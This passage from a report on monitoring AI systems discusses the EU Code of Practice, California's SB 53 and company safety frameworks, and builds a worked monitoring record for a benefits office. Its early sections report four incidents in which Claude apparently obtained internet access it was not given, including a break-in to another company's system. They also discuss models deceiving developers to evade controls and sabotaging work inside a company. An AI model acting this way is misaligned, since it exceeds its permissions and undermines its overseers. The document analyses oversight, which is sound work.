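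Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that this flagged. The wider search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity.

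The January case went unnoticed for about seven months, so the February risk report could not have considered it. The later search was much more thorough, but it relied partly on an AI model to review the behaviour of AI models. Having people read a random sample of the flagged and unflagged transcripts would help show how many problems such a search misses.

Incidents can also change how companies train their models. Cotra notes that after a wave of misalignment incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) to improve safety.

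In November 2026, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases, the structured arguments that Waymo also uses, and that it would review a model before each move to wider use. One review comes before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Reviewing at these points is useful because each move changes the exposure. Safe use by ten researchers in an isolated environment is weak evidence about what a model will do when thousands of employees let it edit company software, and even weaker evidence about what millions of strangers will do with it.

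However, staged reviews need to be backed up by scheduled ones, because a model could remain in staff use for a year without moving to the next stage while employees gradually gave it more tools and permissions. A safety case could address this by listing the permissions it assumes and requiring a new review when someone adds to them.

### Duties in the European Union and California

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*, which roughly means risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market or society at large. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter appeared in July 2025. California's SB 53 is binding, and its main duties apply to large developers of frontier models. The law defines a *catastrophic risk* as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or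 to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangerous uses or behaviours of a model.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular update on risk | New model report at least every six months for the provider's most capable models | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
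| Review of the company's framework | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the updates and reports | The EU's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour reports |

The six-month rule in the Code has exceptions. A provider needn't update its report if, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. But the provider must update the report sooner if it has reason to believe that its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples include new capabilities, changes in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses.

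The Code also calls for providers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their argument would fail. This is the best solution so far to the problem of ratings becoming outdated. If Anthropic's rating depends mainly on a model's limited covert capabilities, its report could list the test results that would invalidate the rating, and METR could check whether a new model had reached them.

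Providers need information from actual use to know when those conditions arise, so the Code requires *post-market monitoring*. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for people who find flaws. Providers must also give independent evaluators access to their models. These methods should catch many kinds of misuse, but they are less suited to sabotage inside the company, where there may be no outside user to report it.

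Measure 8.1 of the Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

| Responsibility | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks |
| Ownership | Managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking how the process works |
| Assurance | Giving the board or another independent body evidence that the process is adequate |

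The separation resembles the one that US bank regulators wanted between a model's owner and the people who validate it, and is valuable for the same reason. But a company can fill all four roles with its own employees, so the separation doesn't guarantee an outside view.

The Code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Sidhu and colleagues set out SB 53's narrower definition of an incident, which covers death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Such deception counts even if nobody is hurt, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

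Including deception is a strength of SB 53, because waiting for injuries would be far too late. But the four Claude incidents would probably fall outside the definition, because no injuries have been reported and a model that breaks into another company's system does not necessarily deceive its own developer. Developers therefore need internal triggers broader than the legal ones.

SB 53's quarterly summaries are more frequent than the EU's reports and cover models that the public can't use. However, developers can propose a different schedule, and the summaries go to the state rather than the public. The quality of a summary is also limited by the quality of the assessment behind it, and METR has found two of Anthropic's assessments inadequate.

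### How company frameworks compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The "best practice" column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

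| Area | Median score | Best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The most important result for monitoring is that every company scored below 25% on defining its *risk tolerance*, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each threshold for danger with a threshold for safeguards. For example, once a model can complete a certain set of sabotage tasks, the company might have to show that its monitors catch 99% of planted attempts, and pause if they don't. Without such figures, two companies could both call a risk "low" when one risk is ten times as great as the other.

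Vague wording may also protect companies legally, because it is much easier to prove that a company missed a 99% target than that it failed to act "as appropriate". SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, not what the companies do or how well they do it, and the scoring involved judgement. Three of the co-authors had helped write the proposal the criteria came from. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the 34% score does not apply to the current version. AI companies might be right to avoid exact probabilities for events they barely know how to model, but they could still set measurable limits for things they can test, such as how often a monitor misses planted attacks.

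A July 2026 survey of corporate monitoring policies by Sidhu and colleagues compares what companies disclose about monitoring after release. It describes three layers of automated detection. Fast filters and classifiers screen requests and answers as they happen. Slower classifiers that use more computing power then examine the flagged conversations. Other software periodically reviews collected logs and can find patterns that the fast checks miss.

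This arrangement suits harms that develop at different speeds. A filter can block a request for help with a weapon before the model answers, while detecting a model that slightly weakens many pieces of safety research might require months of logs. However, Sidhu and colleagues found no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting, which makes companies' practices hard to compare. Their proposed guidelines would help, but disclosing practices shows only that a company says it has a monitor. Showing that the monitor works requires evidence about what it misses, and METR based its doubts about Anthropic's monitoring on examples that the public never saw.

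## What a monitoring record should contain

METR could challenge Anthropic's risk rating because Anthropic had written down the claims behind it. A benefits office also needs a written record, though not a 186-page risk report. The record should state which harms the office watches for, how it measures them and who must act on the results. Without it, people can't easily tell whether a check is overdue, and the reason for a threshold may be lost when the person who chose it leaves. Several published guides cover parts of such a record, but they mostly let the organisation choose the numbers.

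### What the published guides ask for

The Hourglass Model, from Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues' *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022), lists 67 tasks for organisations that develop or use AI. It covers a system's performance and its impact on people separately, with metrics, alarm thresholds and assigned responsibilities for each. It also distinguishes routine monitoring from *health checks*, which are regular reviews of whether the system's uses, users and surroundings have changed and whether the monitoring still makes sense. A health check might reveal, for example, that a benefits office has started using its software for a second benefit and that nobody is monitoring this new use.

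The model's main weakness is that one person, the "AI System Owner", approves the system for use and then oversees nearly all of its monitoring. The 2011 US bank guidance generally kept those roles apart.

The US Department of Defense's *RAI Toolkit*, announced by its AI office in November 2023 (CDAO, *Responsible AI Toolkit*, 2023), has project teams list each risk with its rating before and after safeguards, how they will monitor and measure it, and who is responsible. Once a system is in use, teams also plan for drift, misuse and staff losing their skills, and for switching the system off or rolling it back. The department's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire* has separate questions on who triages incidents and who monitors harms. The teams' answers are a good basis for a record organised by harm. But teams can export them as a PDF, and a PDF saved at launch will soon be out of date unless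 somebody returns to the questions.

Australia's government standard is more specific about alerts. The Australian Government's *Statement 37* recommends that agencies define severity levels, a threshold for each level, who receives the alert and how. *Statement 38* requires them to test systems periodically, monitor drift and assess whether human oversight works. It notes that watching people use a system may reveal more than a survey, and suggests checking whether some groups are not using the system at all. *Statement 39* requires a severity level for each incident and protocols for finding its root cause. These statements leave a gap, however, because agencies must monitor drift using predefined metrics but are only advised to define thresholds. An agency could therefore track a metric without setting a level at which anyone must act.

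ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025) gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people and society. It is most useful for choosing what should trigger a new assessment. Its final draft lists changes that should make an organisation consider one, including changes in the system's users, data, performance, surroundings and legal requirements. The organisation should complete the assessment before it makes the change. The draft also lists the system's risk level as one factor in deciding when to assess it, but doesn't specify how often to assess systems at each level. According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, approval procedures should specify who signs off.

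NIST's AI Risk Management Framework addresses the same topic in one sentence, Govern 1.5, under which organisations should plan ongoing monitoring and periodic review, define who does what, and determine how often to review. NIST has also matched this sentence to the clauses on risk and impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, so organisations following both can probably keep a single record. The framework, which NIST is now updating, deliberately does not specify how often to review.

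The guidelines by Sidhu and colleagues are the most detailed on monitoring itself. They recommend monitoring riskier systems more often and in more detail, and setting a target for the average time to detect an incident. If detection takes longer than the target, a rule set in advance should require a further step, such as an external audit. The guidelines also recommend logging changes to safeguards, procedures and oversight as well as to the model, and storing logs so that tampering can be detected. Staff may combine or suppress repeated alerts, except in the most severe categories.

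### The fields

The record below draws on all of these guides. It has one entry for each harm, because a single entry for the whole system would hide differences in how fast harms develop and whom they affect.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Harm and affected group | One kind of harm to one identifiable group |
| Inherent risk | How often the harm would occur without safeguards, and how severe it would be, with reasons |
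| Safeguards assumed | Each safeguard, the share of harm it should prevent, and the evidence for that share |
| Residual risk | What remains if the safeguards work as assumed, with reasons |
| Metric and formula | What staff count, what they divide it by, and over what period |
| Data source | Which cases the metric covers and who supplies the correct answers |
| Known error | How often the check raises false alarms or misses a real problem, and whom the data leave out |
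| Tool and version | The script, test set or scoring guide in use |
| Cadence and triggers | The normal interval, and the events that require an extra check |
| Threshold and action | The value at which somebody must act, and what that person must do |
| People | Who measures, who decides, and who decides when that person is away |
| Privacy and retention | What staff may collect, who may see it, and when they must delete it |
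| Change history | Dated changes to the system, its safeguards or the record itself, with reasons |

A monitoring record should label each risk rating by how well the office knows it. Sidhu and colleagues' template for incident reports has people mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and the same labels would work well for risk ratings. An office that writes only "caseworkers catch 99% of errors" will soon treat the figure as a fact. Adding "estimated from drills in January" lets a reader see what the figure is based on and when it was last tested.

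The field for a metric's known error is easy to leave out because it makes the metric look worse. Without it, a manager can't tell whether a clean result is good news or just what a small sample usually shows. The US Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* includes questions about gaps in measurement, limits to its precision, and error rates in different parts of the population.

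Different people should measure the results and decide how to respond to them, because a head of casework who ran the drills and also answered for the results would be tempted to pick easy files. The decision-maker also needs a deputy, since a threshold may be crossed while the decision-maker is away. If each is away 10% of the time, independently, at least one of them is available 99% of the time.

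Privacy limits can conflict with most of the other fields, because incidents are harder to trace with less personal data. The office should therefore set a separate limit for each harm. A check for wrongful refusals needs applicants' whole files, while a check on letters may not need any data from real applicants.

### A completed record for the benefits office

The record below is for the county office in the worked example. The office receives 2,000 applications a month, and 5% of them include translated documents. Suppose drills have shown that its caseworkers catch about 99% of the wrong refusals that the software recommends, but all the drill files so far were in English.

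| Harm and affected group | Inherent risk | Safeguards assumed | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal of applicants with English documents | 38 a month (estimated from re-decided cases) | Caseworkers catch 99% (estimated from drills) | Low: about 5 a year |
| A letter reveals the address of an applicant hiding from a violent partner | Possibly fatal, likelihood unknown | A block keeps confidential addresses out of letters (effectiveness unknown) | Unknown, so treated as high |
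| Gradual rise in wrongful refusals of applicants with translated documents | 2 a month now, but could grow unnoticed | Caseworkers catch half (a guess, because they read the same machine translation as the software) | Medium: about 12 a year |
| Caseworkers stop catching wrong refusals, which affects all applicants | 40 a month during a complete lapse | Drills every 12 days reveal a lapse | Low: about 4 a year, if review lapses once every two years |

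Filling in the safeguards separately for each group has already shown that applicants with translated documents, who are 5% of the total, would suffer 12 of the 17 wrongful refusals expected each year when the software and the review are working normally. That estimate depends on a guess about how well caseworkers check translations, so the office should run a drill with translated files soon.

The measurements follow from these risks. The sample sizes and intervals come from the worked example.

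| Harm | Metric | Data source and tool | Known error | Cadence and triggers | Average time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals, English documents | Wrong refusals recommended ÷ applications re-decided | 1,140 random applications; sampling script 3.1 | 20% chance of missing a doubling | Yearly, and after every software update | 9 months |
| Leaked address | Letters showing the address ÷ 300 test letters | Invented applicants; letter test 2.0 | No failures shows only that the block fails less than 1% of the time | Monthly, and before any update or new type of letter | 2 weeks |
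| Wrongful refusals, translated documents | Running score: doubles with each wrong refusal, falls about 2% with each correct recommendation | All 100 applications a month, re-decided by staff who read the language; scoring script 1.4 | Up to 5% chance of a false alarm between restarts | Monthly, with a restart every six months and when the translation tool changes | 4 months or more for a doubling |
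| Failure of review | Planted wrong refusals missed ÷ 50 | Drill files, set 7 | 1.4% chance of a false alarm; 11% chance of missing a slip to 90% caught | Every 12 days, and after changes in staffing or caseload | About a week |

The software check for English documents is the slowest, although wrong recommendations are the most frequent problem. This makes sense only because caseworkers stop nearly all wrong recommendations, an assumption that the drills test every 12 days.

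The check on translated documents is the most expensive. Re-deciding 100 applications a month at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours, which costs about $19,500 a year at $65 an hour. The office could re-decide half as many, but it would take about twice as long to notice a rise in errors.

| Harm | Threshold and required action | Who measures | Who decides (deputy) | Privacy and retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
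| Wrongful refusals, English documents | 39 or more errors, if the last check found 23: return to the previous version | Statistics officer | Head of casework (deputy head) | Keep sampled files for 18 months and totals for ten years |
| Leaked address | One failure: stop automatic letters that day and check those sent since the last clean test | Software tester | Office director (head of legal services) | Use no real addresses; keep results for five years |
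| Wrongful refusals, translated documents | Score of 20: staff who read the language decide every recommended refusal | Statistics officer | Head of casework (deputy head) | Record that documents were translated, but not nationality |
| Failure of review | Three or more misses: a second caseworker reads every recommended refusal | Quality officer | Head of casework (deputy head) | Report results by team; delete individual scores after three months |

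A real record should list names and phone numbers next to the job titles. The office keeps sampled files for 18 months so that it can compare each yearly check with the previous one. It deletes individual drill scores quickly because caseworkers who feared losing their jobs over them would have a strong reason to warn one another about planted files, and the drill would then measure very little.

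### Following one alert through the record

On 1 March, the office moves the software's recommendation above the applicant's documents on the caseworkers' screen, to save them scrolling. In the regular drill on 10 March, caseworkers miss five of the 50 planted files. If they still caught 99% of wrong refusals, they would miss five or more by chance in only about one drill in 7,000.

The quality officer calls the head of casework, who is on holiday, and then the deputy. From that afternoon, a second caseworker reads every recommended refusal. The deputy can act without first understanding the cause or holding a meeting, because the action is already written in the record.

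The deputy waits before changing the rating, because a drill result that crosses a threshold is likely to be worse than usual, and estimating the new miss rate from it would probably exaggerate the problem. On 12 March, the quality officer plants 100 new files, and the first readers miss nine. They are catching about 91% of wrong refusals, with a 95% interval from roughly 84% to 95%.

The change history points to the new screen as a possible cause. Computer logs support this, because the median time caseworkers spend on a recommended refusal has fallen from six minutes to two since 1 March. On 15 March, the deputy restores the old screen. Senior caseworkers also re-read the 165 or so refusals the office sent between the change and the alert, which takes about 41 hours. They find two wrongful refusals, and the office pays both households what it owes them.

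| Date | Entry in the change history | Entered by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Screen now shows the recommendation above the documents | Software manager |
| 10 March | Drill: 5 of 50 missed. Second readings begin | Quality officer |
| 12 March | Repeat drill: 9 of 100 missed | Quality officer |
| 15 March | Share of errors caught lowered from 99% to 91% (estimated). Old screen restored | Deputy head of casework |
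| 15 March | Software check moved from yearly to every three months | Deputy head of casework |
| 15 March | "Any change to the caseworkers' screen" added as a trigger for a drill | Deputy head of casework |

With caseworkers catching 91% of wrong refusals, the expected number of wrongful refusals among applicants with English documents rises from about 5 a year to 41, even though the software is as accurate as before. The deputy therefore changes the residual rating from low to medium. To set the new interval between software checks, the office uses the pessimistic end of the range, where caseworkers catch only 84% of wrong refusals. The interval formula then gives about three months instead of a year.

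The old screen has probably solved the problem, but the office needs evidence before it relaxes the schedule. To prove a 99% catch rate, caseworkers would have to get through 300 planted files without a miss. Caseworkers who really do catch 99% would manage this only about 5% of the time, so requiring that proof could keep the stricter schedule in place for years. The office settles for a 97% rating, which three or fewer misses in 300 files would support. With that rating, it could stop the second readings and check the software about every seven months.

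The record had triggers for changes in staffing and caseload but not for changes to the screen, which nobody had thought of as part of the safeguard. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 recommends reassessing before such a change. If the office had tried the new screen in a drill in February, it would have had roughly a 90% chance of finding the problem before any applicant lost money.

### Whether such records improve decisions

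Little direct evidence shows that records like this lead to better or faster decisions. Mäntymäki and colleagues tested the Hourglass Model with one large Finnish financial company, but their paper gives no figures on whether the company found problems sooner or made better decisions. They call for case studies comparing how different organisations put AI governance into practice.

Studies of other templates have mostly looked at whether people can use them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* presents a template for human oversight that came out of a research seminar and was refined in several case studies. It would suit the office's entry on caseworkers' review, since its purposes include exposing design flaws, unclear responsibilities and dependencies. *TechOps* (2025) provides documentation templates for the EU AI Act, with sections for monitoring procedures and version history, which were revised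 after feedback from users. Such feedback can show that a form is clear and complete, but not that an office with the form protects people better than one without it.

Sidhu and colleagues describe their guidelines as starting points, not final specifications. They also reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found that only about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. The other companies may have unpublished processes, but outsiders can't check them. NIST (2026) also heard repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring methods, so the shortage of tested templates is already recognized.

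The real cases give reason to doubt that documents stay current or lead to action. The Canadian assessment of the employment insurance model omitted the size and frequency of the planned sample. Anthropic published regular risk reports during part of the eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

Records more clearly benefit outsiders, such as METR and the students who searched for New York's hiring audits, because even a poor record gives an auditor something specific to dispute.

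An office could run a small experiment to test its own record. It could give 40 managers from different teams the same invented alert, let a random half use the record while the others use their ordinary files, and count how many in each group choose the right action within half an hour. With 20 managers in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to about 89%. Detecting a smaller improvement would require many more managers, though it would also be a weaker reason to maintain the record.

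Checking whether the record is current takes even less work. Once a quarter, someone outside the casework team could pick ten entries at random and check that they are accurate. They might check whether the named deputy still works there, whether the office still runs version 3.1 of the script, and whether the last three drills happened on time. If two or three entries are wrong, the ratings are probably out of date too.

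### The objection that it becomes paperwork

Many people who have filled in compliance forms will suspect that this record would become another one. The suspicion is justified, because the guides are long and staff who must answer so many questions will copy last year's answers. The Hourglass Model has 67 tasks. The Australian standard has 42 statements, according to Information Age's *Australia sets AI standards for public sector*, and the three on monitoring and incidents alone contain 18 criteria.

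People filling in monitoring records under deadline are likely to copy text that doesn't fit, since this seems to have happened even in a carefully prepared framework. In the Hourglass Model's task on monitoring impacts, the system's owner is supposed to act if "version control processes" reveal a breach of impact standards. The sentence seems to come from an earlier task about version control, where it makes sense.

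Keeping this record costs little for one important system, but the total grows quickly with the number of systems. If updating each entry takes two hours a quarter, the county office's four entries take 32 hours a year. That costs about $2,100, or around 4% of the roughly $53,000 the office spends on the checks themselves. An organisation that kept four entries for each of 200 systems would spend 6,400 hours a year, the work of three or four full-time employees, and most of those systems would probably not warrant that effort.

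Official bodies have responded to the worry about paperwork, but not very convincingly. NIST describes the suggestions that accompany its framework as voluntary and "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety", but voluntary suggestions can become compulsory in practice when a customer or an auditor asks for them. Information Age reports that the Australian agency says its standard isn't about adding more processes, but an agency that has to meet 18 criteria will need some process.

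It is better to keep full records only where they are likely to matter. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 describes a short preliminary assessment for deciding which systems need a full one. A tool that suggests meeting times could have a single line in an inventory, with an instruction to reassess it if someone starts using it to schedule benefit interviews. Staff can avoid work by calling a system unimportant, so someone else should recheck a random sample of those judgements each year.

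Software can also fill in many of the fields. Logs already contain version numbers, test dates, error counts and missed deadlines, and the Australian standard recommends automating monitoring, alerts and reports. People should write only what software can't reliably supply, such as why the office trusts a safeguard and who will act if it fails. This would reduce the copying, but an automated dashboard can still show green lights after a data feed has stopped, so each automatic entry should show when it last received new data.

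EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan, so they can only decide how useful to make it. Offices with more freedom can drop a field if it hasn't affected a decision or helped anyone check one for two years, but they should keep fields that track rare, severe harms. For example, the threshold for leaked addresses may never be reached in real use, but the office can check whether it works by planting a faulty letter in the monthly test and timing how long it takes someone to stop the mail.
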